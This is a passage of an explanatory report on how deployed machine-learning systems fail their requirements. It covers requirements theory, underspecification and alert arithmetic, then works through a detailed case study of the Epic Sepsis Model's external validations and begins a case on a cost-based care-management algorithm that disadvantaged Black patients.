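# Failures of deployed machine-learning systems in medicine, security monitoring and science, and the requirements they exposed

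## What a requirement is and how a learned system can fail one

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from written rules. Its builders collect data, such as scans, patient records or camera footage, and an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the outputs match the answers attached to the examples. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, schools and shops run them on camera feeds, and scientists use them to search datasets too large for anyone to read. Some of these systems have failed badly in use, sometimes even though no part of the software had broken.

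Engineers knew about that sort of failure long before machine learning became common. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, contrasts ordinary programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, with cases where the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the results are disastrous. He argues that the mistake in those cases lies in the requirements, because people failed to identify what they needed, worded it obscurely, or reasoned from false beliefs about the system's environment.

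### The world and the machine

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, computer scientists who wrote together in the 1990s, developed a way to keep these things separate. It starts by distinguishing the machine, which engineers build, from the environment. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo summary of their definitions, describes the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Zave later wrote that the environment is "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

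A requirement, then, is a condition that stakeholders (the people who use a system, pay for it or live with its effects) need to hold in the world once the system is in use. A specification describes what the system itself must do, stated in terms of its inputs and outputs. Between them stands the domain assumption, a statement about the setting of use that must be true for the specification to secure the requirement. With R for the requirements, S for the specification and D for the domain assumptions, the relation between them is

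D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if the assumptions are true and the system meets its specification, the requirement holds. Jackson, who uses slightly different notation, insists that R must be deducible from the assumptions and the specification with no further knowledge of the environment. If the deduction needs another fact about how nurses work or how doors open, that fact belongs in D, where someone can check it.

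*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor drops a coin into a slot and pushes the barrier to a halfway point, after which it keeps rotating by itself and nudges the visitor in. A small computer can lock and unlock the barrier. The zoo wants to prevent anyone from entering without paying and to let anyone who has paid enter. Payments and entries need not alternate, because a teacher with a school party may prefer to put in all the coins at once. The rule against free entry is therefore that the number of entries must never exceed the number of payments.

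That is a requirement and not yet a specification, because the computer receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives a signal for each coin and each push, and it can send two signals of its own, lock and unlock. It has no means of making anybody pay. The route from the software to the zoo's wish therefore runs through facts about the turnstile. Nobody can enter without first pushing, the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone in, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given those facts, one specification that works is to keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins, and unlocked the rest of the time. The argument then fits on one line:

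entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The left-hand inequality comes from the mechanism alone. The right-hand one comes from the software and the fact that a lock stops pushes. Even this short argument relies on a further, unstated assumption that the lock engages before the next visitor reaches the barrier.

### How a system that works can still fail people

The relation gives four places to look when something goes wrong, and the turnstile can illustrate each of them.

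Suppose a visitor in a wheelchair can't enter the zoo because the barrier is too narrow. The zoo never asked for a gate that wheelchair users could pass through, so nobody designed one. Everything in R holds, and the fault is that R left out something people needed.

Or suppose a teenager jumps the barrier, entering without a push, which the assumptions ruled out. The software's counts still agree, but the zoo has lost a ticket sale. *Gathering Requirements*, a 2023 lecture from Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, gives a real and much worse example, the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. Reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, was supposed to be available only on the ground. The software could not directly detect whether the plane was on the ground, so it checked for weight on both landing gears or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway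 the wheels failed to turn, the software overrode the pilot's attempt to brake with the engines, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

Assumptions can also be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook (2004), in the draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?*, imagines a door that opens with a password. It keeps strangers out of an office where staff remember their passwords and keep them private. The same door doesn't keep strangers out of a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them. Installing a machine can itself make an assumption false. Jackson points out that D has to describe the environment as it will be with the system running, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

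A third kind of problem arises when every assumption is true but the specification is inadequate. Suppose the specification is to unlock the barrier when a coin drops and lock it after the next push. A teacher puts in thirty coins for thirty children. The software meets its specification by locking the barrier after the first child goes through, but this leaves twenty-nine children who have paid stuck outside.

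The fourth kind of failure is the ordinary bug, where the system violates S. For example, the counter resets after a power cut and loses its record of who has paid. Bugs may be the least common of the four, though people tend to think of them first when they hear that software has failed. The Machine Learning in Production lecture cites a 2007 US National Research Council investigation as finding that bugs in code account for only 3% of fatal software accidents, and that poorly understood requirements or usability problems account for most of the rest. That figure is second-hand and predates most of today's learned systems, so it is better evidence of a long-standing pattern than of its present size.

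Easterbrook divides the checks that would catch these faults into verification and validation. Verification covers whether the program satisfies its specification, and whether the specification meets the requirements if the domain properties hold. Validation covers whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and domain properties. He thinks a computer could conceivably check the program against its specification. Validation requires someone to study the office or the care home.

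### Absent, unverified and violated requirements

Someone reconstructing a failure from public documents rarely has D, S and R neatly written out. The documents more often show whether anyone stated a condition, whether anyone tested it, and what happened afterwards. Three labels fit that kind of evidence:

- An absent requirement is a needed condition that nobody stated before deployment.
- An unverified requirement is a condition that somebody stated or claimed but never tested in the setting of use.
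- A violated requirement is a stated condition that evidence shows the system or its operators broke.

Different labels can apply to the same requirement at different times. If the zoo advertises that nobody gets in free but has never watched its gate, the requirement is unverified. Once a camera records the teenagers getting in free, the requirement also counts as violated. The earlier failure to verify it still matters, because watching the gate for a week before opening day would have exposed the problem.

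A false assumption is a cause of failure rather than a fourth class of failure, and the class depends on what people wrote down and checked. When an assumption is false, we lose our reason to believe that R holds, although R may still hold by luck (no teenager happens to jump). If nobody tested the assumption at the site, the requirement that depends on it is unverified. If people stated the requirement and it failed because the assumption was false, the failure is a violation without a bug. Some assumptions are also duties that someone has to carry out. "A guard watches the barrier" is a domain assumption to the programmer, but if nobody told the guard, it is an absent requirement on the staff.

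### What changes when the behaviour is learned

Suppose the zoo admits children under five for free and installs a camera to recognise them. No programmer can write down, in terms of pixels, what a four-year-old looks like. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is similarly unclear how anyone would specify formally that an image contains a car. So the builders collect photographs of past visitors, attach an answer to each, choose a score to maximise, and train a model. The photographs, answers and score serve as the specification, which for the coin slot was written down.

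According to the National Academies, the data specify how a machine-learning component should behave, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input that falls between known examples should get a response that falls between their answers. A toddler in a snowsuit may not fall between any of the known examples if all the photographs were taken in July.

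The zoo has no birth certificates, so the builders take the answers, which practitioners call labels, from till records of which ticket the clerk sold. The ticket type is a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of the quantity people care about. Some parents understate a child's age by a year, so their five-year-olds are recorded as under-fives. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly would reproduce these false ages too, and no test against the same till records would reveal them.

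The choice of model also depends on the metric, the score used to compare versions. If the builders keep whichever version is right most often, wrongly charging a four-year-old counts the same as wrongly letting in a ten-year-old. The zoo's managers may think one of those mistakes far worse than the other, but their preference won't affect which model they get unless someone builds it into the metric.

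The relation D, S ⊨ R still applies, but it becomes conditional. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes REAL, a requirements framework for learned systems. The paper observes that S is now often only partly determined and that the assumptions in D are often implicit. A system may satisfy its requirements under one set of conditions and break them under another that its builders would also have considered normal use.

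The usual way of testing a model makes this easy to miss. Builders set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and measure performance on the part they set aside. The result estimates performance only on future cases from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of people, equipment and circumstances. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies describe several sources of it. The training data may not have covered part of the setting, or may have come from a simulator. Cases that were rare in training may also become common, which matters because statistical learning tends to achieve low overall error by doing worse on rare cases. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and moved to one that treats mainly military veterans or people from rural areas. The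 standard protection is external validation, which means testing the model on data from a place or period not used to build it.

Practitioners seem to find it hard to write any of this down. *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car industry. The interviewees said they lacked clear definitions of the context of use, which they needed to work out their data requirements, and had no guidelines for measuring whether the data were varied enough. The interviews show experienced people working without a written D, though ten are too few to show how common this is. A written D has practical uses. If the data requirement includes a minimum image brightness, for instance, engineers can build a monitor that raises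 an alarm when the camera's pictures are too dark.

### Underspecification

A further gap exists even when the builders' data, label and metric are all sensible. Training usually starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers give different models, which can have near-identical test scores but behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) called this problem underspecification, the name now in general use. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

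One medical experiment used ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the last stage of training. They scored similarly on 3,712 standard test images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied more than the smaller sample could easily explain (p = 0.007).

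They also trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from the records of US veterans, using three network designs and five random starts for each. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100. The researchers then altered the test records by moving events to another time of day and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance dropped by different amounts in different models. The alterations reversed decisions in both of two models that differed only in random start, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

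D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from plain distribution shift. If the only problem were that the training data were wrong for the new setting, identically trained models should fail in the same way. These models failed in different ways, which means the test had not constrained that part of their behaviour. Many models satisfy S, but only some of them secure R, and the builders have little basis for picking one that does.

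More recently, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement for individual patients in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 medical-image classifiers in batches of fifty, again varying only the random start. In their main comparison, statistical tests could distinguish only two models from the best in their batch. Yet the share of images on which the fifty models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell task to 50% in one breast-ultrasound task. The 50% is less serious than it sounds, because an image counts as unstable if even one of the fifty models disagrees, and because the ultrasound models made more errors, which leaves more room for disagreement.

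The amount of disagreement found also depends on which models are compared. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports a gap between two kinds of model in 5.7% of patient subgroups, and a gap between at least one pair out of five models in 42.4%. Some of that increase was inevitable, because five models make ten pairs and not all five met the study's own standard for near-equal performance. The rankings of subgroups by vulnerability were nearly uncorrelated from one split of the data to another (a correlation of 0.032). The existence of underspecification in medical models therefore looks well established, but its size in any given product remains unknown until someone trains alternative models and compares their predictions.

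### Measuring a system that raises alerts

Most learned systems in hospitals and security work give each case a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Several measures describe how well these systems perform, and people confuse the measures often enough to cause problems.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition sought is present. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are true cases, and it is what a nurse or a guard experiences, since it is the chance that the alert in front of them is real. Bayes' formula connects the four:

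PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the rate of true alerts. The bottom line adds the rate of false ones.

A system might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and look for something present in 1 case in 1,000. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 would have it, and the system would flag 90 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts would be true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) would be about 1.8%. Staff would answer roughly 55 false alarms for each real one.

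The table varies the base rate and the specificity and keeps the sensitivity at 90%.

| Base rate | Specificity | True alerts per 100,000 cases | False alerts per 100,000 cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

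The bottom row matters because builders often test on sets in which about half the examples are positive, since rare cases are expensive to collect. A system that is right in 95% of its alerts on such a set can be right in under 2% of them at a school gate, even though the software, its sensitivity and its specificity are the same. Raising sensitivity to catch all 100 real cases instead of 90 would only lift the PPV from 1.8% to 2.0%. The false alarms come from the huge number of non-cases, so only higher specificity or a narrower choice of whom to screen would help much.

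Plain accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a system that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the system in the example.

Developers of clinical models most often quote AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An AUROC of 0.8 means that the true case gets the higher score in four pairs out of five. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it does not change with the base rate or require a choice of threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how well a model will work on a ward. Two hospitals can have the same AUROC but very different numbers of false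 alarms, and a model with a high AUROC can still send alerts after the doctor has already noticed the problem. If the requirement is that staff can act on the alerts they receive, someone has to test this at the threshold, base rate and time of day that will apply when staff use the model.

### Where the evidence comes from

What outsiders know about failures in deployed systems comes mainly from a few kinds of document, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

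Independent studies are usually the strongest evidence that a system failed a requirement. Researchers with no stake in the product compare its outputs with what happened to the patients, or rerun an analysis on the original data. Findings from one hospital may not apply to others. Researchers also seldom get to read a vendor's design documents, so their studies tend to be more reliable about what went wrong than about why.

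Regulators can demand internal emails and test records, and their complaints sometimes contain the only public account of what a company checked before launch. But a complaint presents only one side's case. Companies often settle without admitting anything, and the claims then remain allegations that no court has tested.

A post-mortem is a company's own account of an incident. The sequence of events is generally reliable because the company's engineers have the logs. But the company also decides what to leave out, and its claims about how much harm it caused or whether there were earlier warnings need support from other sources.

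Corrections and retractions in scientific journals are admissions of particular errors. When authors correct their own paper, the admission is believable because it goes against their interest, but it does not show that the rest of the paper is right.

The absence of a requirement is the hardest thing to establish from any of these sources, because a vendor may have written the requirement down, and even tested it, in a file it never released. Calling a requirement absent therefore usually means that nobody has found it in public documents, and a lawsuit or a leak could change that classification.

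## The Epic Sepsis Model: alerts that came late or not at all

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis is hard to recognise. Karandeep Singh, a physician who studied the Epic Sepsis Model, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but often can't tell while it is happening.

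A program that monitors every patient's record and warns of sepsis early could save lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, built one called the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of hospitals began using it before anyone outside the company had published an adequate test.

### What the model did

The first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. It multiplies each fact in the patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

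p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, test results, drugs and procedures. Training sets the b's, and the penalty keeps them small so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on quirks of its training data. Epic's version gave a score from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

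The software recalculated the score every 15 or 20 minutes (published accounts differ) throughout a patient's stay. When the score reached a threshold, an alert prompted staff to check the patient and consider treatment for sepsis. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

The hospital needed septic patients to get treatment sooner than they would have without the software. The software only produces a score, so meeting this need depends on several domain assumptions. The score has to rise before staff act, and the person who receives the alert has to take it seriously and have time to respond.

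Epic also needed labels to train the model, and no instrument records the moment sepsis begins. According to the University of Michigan, Epic used two proxies. It counted a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset from the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or billed would count as healthy, although an alarm would be most useful for these patients. Singh complained that the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He objected to Epic's choice of definition, which he said did not match what hospitals and patients care about.

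### The first large outside test

Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They replaced the billing label with a composite of two definitions of sepsis, one from federal disease surveillance and one combining diagnosis codes with signs of inflammation and organ failure. They excluded stays in which staff could have received real alerts, because those alerts might have changed the treatment.

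Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of chance.

The abstract by Wong and colleagues gives enough numbers to reconstruct what would have happened with an alert at a score of 6:

| | Score reached 6 | Score stayed below 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

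Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, and the model flagged 18% of them. Its sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), so it missed two in three septic patients. Its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The paper originally gave this number as 15, and *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected it to 8. Choosing 6,971 stays at random would have found about 463 septic patients, so the model found less than twice as many as chance would have.

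Even the figure of 843 overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already given all but 183 of these patients timely antibiotics. Those 183 were 7% of all septic patients. News coverage sometimes misreported this as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed.

Epic said in a statement, quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that its model would likely have identified the same 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. This is a reasonable point, since it amounts to about four patients a week over ten and a half months. But the model would have flagged around 22 new patients every day, or 38 for each of the 183. The study also used past records, so nobody knows how many of the 183 would have got antibiotics sooner if the alerts had been live.

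### How a doctor's order gets into the score

Suppose a patient with pneumonia develops a fever at two in the afternoon. The model's latest score is 4, too low to trigger an alert. Ten minutes later a doctor sees the patient, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. At a quarter past two the software recalculates the score using the updated electronic record, which now includes both orders. The antibiotic order raises the score because patients in the training data who got antibiotics were more likely to have sepsis. The new score is 7, and the doctor gets an alert about a patient she has already ordered treatment for.

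At 5:00 the lab results come back and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Someone evaluating the model in the usual way would compare the 2:15 alert with this onset time and record a correct prediction almost three hours early, even though the alert came five minutes late from the doctor's point of view.

This is a form of data leakage, which usually means that a model was trained or tested on information it wouldn't have in real use. Here the model does have the information, but too late to help anyone. Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not fully solve the problem. A lactate result (from a blood test that can show that tissues are short of oxygen) is in the record only because somebody ordered the test, and often that person already suspected sepsis.

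*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered. The researchers used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and looked for the first order that suggested a clinician was worried: antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the septic stays, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the same model three times, using a different cut-off each time for which predictions to count.

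| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the AUROC is slightly worse than chance. The PPV is about the same as the base rate, so a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. The first row, which looks excellent, includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis.

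I would be wary of blaming the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47 on leakage, though.

Cutting off the data earlier also gives the model less information. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on clinicians' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data hurt both models about equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and reliance on orders accounts for the other 0.06. An order is also an imperfect sign that doctors have recognized sepsis, since they request lactate tests for other reasons too. Whatever caused the drop, the model could not pick out septic patients before staff had started to act, so it did not work as an early warning.

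The Michigan results come from one hospital, but they have some support from elsewhere. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments in Texas. They also suspected that orders for antibiotics and cultures were influencing the score.

### Would a higher threshold have helped?

Epic objected mainly that the researchers in the 2021 study had used a hypothetical setup without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. The company said a threshold of 6 might suit a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, but ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one to reduce false alarms.

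A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more septic patients, and it can't change the AUROC. It also delays alerts, because a rising score takes longer to reach 8 than 6. EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, reported on a study that compared the model with two older checklists. SIRS counts signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heart rate, and SOFA grades how well the organs are working. At thresholds of 8 to 10, the Epic model had better specificity than the checklists, but it missed more true cases and was slower. Clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score got that high.

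The false alarms matter because staff who receive many useless alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. The new disease had changed the mix of patients, which is a distribution shift. Yet Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC, which measures this ranking, could have missed the increase in alerts.

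The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The University of Michigan reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once, although these hospitals arguably had the most to gain from a good model.

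A model with mediocre accuracy could still help patients if it made a hospital take sepsis more seriously. After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patient outcomes. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which septic patients got antibiotics no faster with the model. Before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts are hard to interpret because hospitals tend to change other parts of their sepsis care at the same time.

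### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Instead of billing codes, Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients' data.

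In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The figures in the table use the score threshold that caught 60% of septic patients at each site.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before first clinician order | Score needed to catch 60% | PPV at that score |
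|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

This is a real improvement. The AUROC barely falls when the researchers discard everything after the first order, so the new model seems to detect something before clinicians act on it. In the patients it correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site.

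The new model's 0.92 isn't comparable to the 0.63 from 2021, because the new study included emergency patients who went home the same day, and they are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. On these same encounters, the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84. At the same sensitivity, the new model roughly doubled the old one's PPV, from 7–14% to 13–26%, which is a fairer comparison.

The 60% figure also excludes some septic patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count. These were 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, so the threshold that caught 60% of the rest caught only about 42% of the total.

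Testing a model while its alerts are live can also make it look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient's organs are also failing, the patient then counts as septic and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

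Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, so that no clinician saw the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. But 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was only 0.75. Discarding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order did not change that figure, but discarding scores recorded after the first lactate order reduced the overall AUROC to 0.75.

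The least favorable results so far come from a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). They silently ran the version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counting each stay once, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

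The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, since a nurse can receive several alerts during one stay. It may also be a harder test than the ones other researchers used. Wong and colleagues, who also scored individual predictions, got 0.75 to 0.86 when they looked four hours ahead. The Tufts team averaged results from separate hours of the stay, so the model gained nothing by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common. The lack of local tuning probably also lowered its score.

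Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, but they didn't measure this drawback. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting on.

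Even an alert that comes before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition might come later than doctors would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the definition. The second model's median correct alert came 4.2 hours before that point at MetroHealth and 1.9 hours before it at Emory. Clinicians are probably quicker to suspect sepsis when reading a case in a sepsis survey than when working on a busy ward, so the true gap may be smaller.

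Other sepsis models appear to perform better. Wong and colleagues judge the new Epic model's overall performance to be generally lower than that reported for three research systems, including Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that went through a published external validation at several sites in 2025. Such comparisons are rough because patients and definitions differ. The Epic model is far more widely used. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

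### The requirements

The model's stated aim was to flag patients before sepsis set in. Because of the labels Epic chose, the published accuracy figures did not establish that it did, so hospitals adopted the first version without knowing whether it met this requirement. The 2024 results show that it did not at Michigan. The second version warns earlier, but nobody has yet shown at these sites that its warnings lead to earlier treatment.

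The same evidence bears on whether the model adds value over clinicians. Epic said the model's purpose was to find patients who might otherwise be missed. The original model did not serve that purpose at Michigan, where it did no better than chance before the first order. The second version ranks patients better than chance at that point, but its effect on deaths remains unverified because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure it.

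No public document sets a requirement for how many false alerts a nurse should have to handle. Epic told each hospital to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. Michigan's committee chose a threshold, but that is a software setting and doesn't specify how much work the staff can absorb. Kamran and colleagues mention a PPV of 60% as a level that might be workable, and neither version of the model has come close to it.

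Hospitals are responsible for validating the model locally. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) argued for this in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published alongside the first Michigan study, and Epic replied that hospitals needed to analyse and tune the model before using it. Yet Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them. Local validation matters even more for the second version of the model. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of septic patients at Michigan, while Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share, so a hospital that copies another's threshold has little idea how many patients it will miss.

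## A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The billing codes that Epic used as labels were a poor record of who had sepsis. Another score that US hospitals used in the same years had a much more accurate label, because insurers record what they pay for each patient almost to the dollar. The score predicted those payments well, but hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed extra care, and they were often not the patients for whom insurers paid the most.

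The extra care is a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives people with complicated illnesses a dedicated nurse, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores for filling those places and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They didn't name the product, but press reports identified it as part of Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum, and the company responded publicly to the findings.

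Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) put the number for Optum's tool at 100 million. Neither figure shows how many people gained or lost a place because of their score.

### From insurance claims to a place in the programme

The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but excluded race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

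At the large academic hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit. A high score improved a patient's chances of enrolment but did not guarantee it, as only 1.3% of the records in the study ended in enrolment.

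Using spending this way involves two substitutions. Health systems would ideally know which patients will benefit most from the programme, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. They therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers then predict cost in place of need.

Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost reasonable in some respects, since sick people generally cost more and the programmes exist partly to save money. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar models. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) explains that hospitals also had financial reasons to care about cost, because they were signing contracts that made them bear part of the risk of expensive patients.

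### Two equally sick patients

Suppose Alice and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Alice lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, and her care next year will cost $10,000. Beth works shifts, has no car and misses appointments, so her care will cost $8,200. The algorithm predicts both figures exactly. If the programme assigns a nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, it will include Alice but not Beth.

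More accurate predictions wouldn't help Beth, because both predictions were already perfect. Hiding her race from the model wouldn't help either, because last year's bills show that she uses less care than other people with the same illnesses.

The same arithmetic works for groups. If people in group g generate c_g dollars of care per condition, then a perfect cost score of R dollars means

average number of conditions = R / c_g

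Costs are $2,500 per condition in Alice's group and $2,050 in Beth's, so a score of $10,000 corresponds to 4 conditions for people like Alice and about 4.9 for people like Beth. People in Beth's group must have about 22% more conditions to get the same score.

### Equal costs, unequal health

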